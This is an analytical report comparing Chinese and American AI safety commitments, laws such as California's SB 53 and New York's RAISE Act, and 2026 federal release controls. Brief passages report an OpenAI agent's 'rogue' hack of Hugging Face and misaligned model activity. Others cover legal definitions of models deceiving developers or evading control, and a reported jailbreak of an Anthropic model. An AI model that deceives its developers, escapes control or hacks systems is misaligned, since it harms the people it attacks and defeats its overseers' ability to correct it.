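Sources disagree about DeepSeek's position. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the company as conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments. According to another account, the second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, which companies could not yet sign, and DeepSeek had just joined other companies in disclosing how it carried out the first round. Concordia AI's report fits this second account better, because it describes the five new companies as joining the original group, which included DeepSeek. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that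 it withdrew, but the disclosures are also weak evidence that it complied, because they are too general to check.

Z.ai's promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to judge because it had a deadline, February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no such framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba for its 2025 index, and METR's count of companies with frameworks that December included no Chinese company. Z.ai still published none for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. It therefore broke a clear promise, even if it publishes a framework later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing a framework, but they are less transparent without one.

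The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The two organizations also used it to evaluate 18 models. The framework shows that Chinese researchers know how to write such a document, but they offered it to developers as a guideline, so companies can ignore it without breaking a commitment.

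### How well have American companies done?

American companies have done better at publishing frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one by the time of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index. Some contain the kind of rule the Seoul commitments call for. Meta, for example, promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and to stop development if the model could uniquely enable such an attack.

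However, the contents often fall short. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, but the institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not done so. Anthropic also hadn't defined the safeguards for its next risk level, ASL-4. One of xAI's thresholds allowed a model to be dishonest in just under half of its answers on MASK, a test of honesty, and the institute found that the company's thresholds weren't tied to specific safeguards. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish thresholds while setting very lenient ones.

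American companies have also weakened or voided earlier pledges, as the institute's 2026 index reported. The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why, so a revision doesn't necessarily break a promise. But the signatories also promised to keep risks below their thresholds. If a company raises a threshold because its new model would exceed the old one, it technically keeps that promise but defeats its purpose.

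AI Frontiers calls global compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy. The leading American signatories have kept more of their promises than Z.ai has, and their published frameworks make it easier to notice when they back away from a promise.

### What companies do in practice

Z.ai took precautions with GLM-5.3 without having a published framework. According to Axios, the company announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, with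 no fixed end date.

The delay fits several of the AIIA commitments, including testing before release, measures for open-source models and disclosure of risks. It falls short of the Seoul standard because Z.ai set the length of the delay in advance and didn't say what result would have led it to keep the weights private. Two weeks may still be enough for defenders to find and fix some flaws.

In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was restricting Kimi on cyber offence. ByteDance's cloud business had promised this kind of structure in the first AIIA commitment, but the department came nearly two years after the signing. Moonshot had made no such promise, so its limits on Kimi can't count as keeping the AIIA commitments. They may have more to do with the attention that Kimi K3's hacking abilities had attracted.

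DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have both spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to Tsinghua CISS. Yet Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in the Chinese industry still focus mainly on immediate matters such as chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright. This is to be expected when regulators check the content of answers and nobody checks whether companies keep their voluntary promises. It also makes the GLM-5.3 delay more informative, since no known rule required it.

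## Is Chinese regulation stricter than American regulation?

Brian Tse (2025), the founder of Concordia AI, argued in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that Chinese regulators are active on AI safety. He called it wrong and dangerous to claim, as people in American policy and technology circles often do, that China doesn't care about AI safety and that the United States would only lose its lead by regulating AI at home. According to Tse, Chinese regulators require safety assessments before companies deploy generative AI and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China had also issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

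The comparison looks worse for the United States because Congress has passed no general AI law. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) called the absence of federal action stark and suggested that American regulators copy China's narrow laws on known risks. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that judgements about the danger of American models rest mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American companies' products.

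The opposing argument is that China is strict about the wrong things, because its mandatory tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, while frontier risks appear in voluntary documents. Officials may also loosen rules that threaten growth. The final Interim Measures, for example, were narrower than the draft. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw China's development-focused agenda as a challenge for the country's new AI safety association. China has generally treated AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, according to Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI’s growing risks*, which summarises New York Times reporting from August 2026.

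Economic pressure weakens American rules too, so it doesn't distinguish the two countries. The content of the rules does.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the American law that deals most directly with frontier risks. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

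SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
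- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without human oversight, so it does not cover a criminal who uses a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack. Much of the hacking misuse that CAISI tested for in GLM-5.2 would therefore fall outside the definition.

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that explains how the company sets risk thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of in-house use, normally every three months. China's Interim Measures don't apply to in-house use.

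However, SB 53 has no pass mark and requires no official approval. Companies choose their own thresholds and can change them, but must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is also narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody can still count if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in met these conditions.

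New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Act also sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to evaluate these developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad.

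The penalties are small for companies of this size. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for OpenAI or Google. Only the attorney general can sue. New York's maximums were originally ten times higher, but an amendment reduced them to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

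### Has California enforced its law?

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

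California responded more firmly to the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models by the end of September. Bonta sued on 16 November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

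The suit shows that an American state will take a leading developer to court over loss of control. But it may not test SB 53, since California can also sue companies under older laws, such as those on unfair business practices. California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December.

### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws since December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict.

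Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The main attempts so far have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

Congress could go further. A House proposal in June would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Two of those subjects are central to SB 53. In November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any rule that protects people more than the federal one. Democrats take control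 of the House in January, which makes that version more likely, but Congress could still displace the state law that protects Californians today.

### How the federal government controlled releases in 2026

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The bodies responsible include the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The order explicitly excluded mandatory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made that system compulsory.

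Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had apparently reacted to Amazon's report of a successful jailbreak rather than relying on formal tests or an agreed threshold.

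OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the US government's request, it instead gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says these steps together amount to licensing. He acknowledges that no single step created a licence but argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes the programme as involuntary pre-approval, so the view isn't confined to the administration's usual opponents.

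The US government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who could see it, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare (Conner, 2026). Developers may face a demanding review, but outsiders can't judge how demanding it is or which risks it addresses.

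These federal measures differ in legal force. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies and places no duty on companies. A compulsory licence would need authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block one without it, according to an essay in Just Security. The export-control order did bind Anthropic, but its legal basis is doubtful, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. No law compelled OpenAI to limit its launch. It did so after a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

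The safety commitments that OpenAI and other developers made to the White House in the autumn are even weaker. The developers promised more internal oversight and independent audits, but the commitments are not binding, and an OpenAI executive said that companies would have to make them more specific.

### The two countries compared

| Subject | China | United States | Which is stricter, and how sure is that? |
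|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Public services complete a security assessment and filing | No legal requirement; the government has informally held back some top models | China for ordinary chatbots (very sure); unclear for the most powerful models |
| Risks tested | 31 kinds of risk, mostly political and social; none specifically covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | SB 53 requires large developers to address all three, with thresholds they choose | China on content, the US on frontier risks (very sure) |
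| Who does the testing | The company can test itself, but against a national standard with pass marks | The company tests under its own framework; government testing is voluntary | China on paper (fairly sure); the US probably has more outside testing for frontier risks |
| What must be made public | The name of the model behind an app and its filing or registration number; labels on some AI-generated content | Safety frameworks, changes to them and summaries of risk assessments | The US on safety information (very sure) |
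| Reach over open-weight models | Publishing weights is generally thought to be exempt; public services built on them are covered | SB 53 covers publication by developers above its thresholds | California on the wording (fairly sure); unknown in practice |
| Penalties actually imposed | Action against more than 14,000 AI products in one campaign; no fines reported | Two models withdrawn for 19 days; one state lawsuit pending; no known SB 53 penalty | China by number of cases (very sure); unclear for frontier risks |

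The open-weight comparison depends on how California's SB 53 defines deployment. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, which fits publishing weights well. The definition of a developer isn't limited to American companies. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so if it trained a Qwen model with enough computing power, the law would appear to require a safety framework and a risk summary from it. Enforcing those requirements against a company in Hangzhou could be difficult.

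SB 53's computing threshold could also miss capable Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that more efficient algorithms make such thresholds less effective and that developers can arrange their training to stay below them. A company short of advanced chips already has a strong reason to train efficiently, so it could produce a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

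Neither country has a good way to withdraw an open-weight model. The export-control order worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic could switch off access. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. The US government may also struggle to write new rules. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court decisions have left it a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

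### Would stricter rules mean safer models?

China is stricter than the United States in two ways that Tse's examples support. More companies must pass an official process before offering a chatbot, and regulators act against more products. That should make Chinese services more consistent in the areas the process examines. But the process hardly examines whether a model will help with a pathogen, so it gives little reason to expect a Chinese model to refuse.

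American law doesn't guarantee such a refusal either. A developer could publish a lenient threshold, follow it and still comply with SB 53. Any American advantage on frontier risks may therefore come from steps that companies take without being legally required to. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI access to models before release since 2024, and other leading companies have since agreed to do so, according to the James Madison Institute. Anthropic also limited Mythos to selected institutions in April, two months before the executive order.

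FAR.AI's comparison of American companies supports this explanation. Anthropic's safeguards withstood the attacks and xAI's did not, though both companies work under the same federal and state laws. Those laws therefore can't explain the difference, and it would be just as hard to attribute a difference between Anthropic and Z.ai to them.

China already has a regulator and a filing procedure, and a defender of this system can answer that adding a test to it is easier than building a system from nothing. Chinese officials also seem more interested in frontier risks than they were. Concordia AI found that concern in China has shifted from what AI systems say to what they do, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. The number of papers on frontier AI safety published in China each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

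The filing system would need substantial changes first. Its pass marks allow some unacceptable answers, which may be tolerable for mild bias but not for instructions on making a nerve agent. Testing for cyber risks requires long tasks with software tools, as in CAISI's evaluation, not just short questions. The assessment would also have to cover the release of weights. China could make these changes, perhaps faster than Congress could pass a law, but changes it has not yet made are not evidence about the models already in use.

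Defenders of China can also fairly reply that American companies can stop their voluntary practices. CAISI has no general power to demand a model, and a developer under commercial pressure might decide that a few weeks of outside testing isn't worth the delay. Federal pressure is no more dependable, because a new administration could drop the unpublished framework, and the current one could use it to reward friends or punish critics, as Conner fears.

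SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework until it publishes a different one, and forbids it to mislead the public about whether it is complying. The framework may be poor, but outsiders can read it and the attorney general can sue over a breach. The Chinese industry commitments have no comparable legal backing, so DeepSeek could stop red-teaming its models without having to tell anyone.
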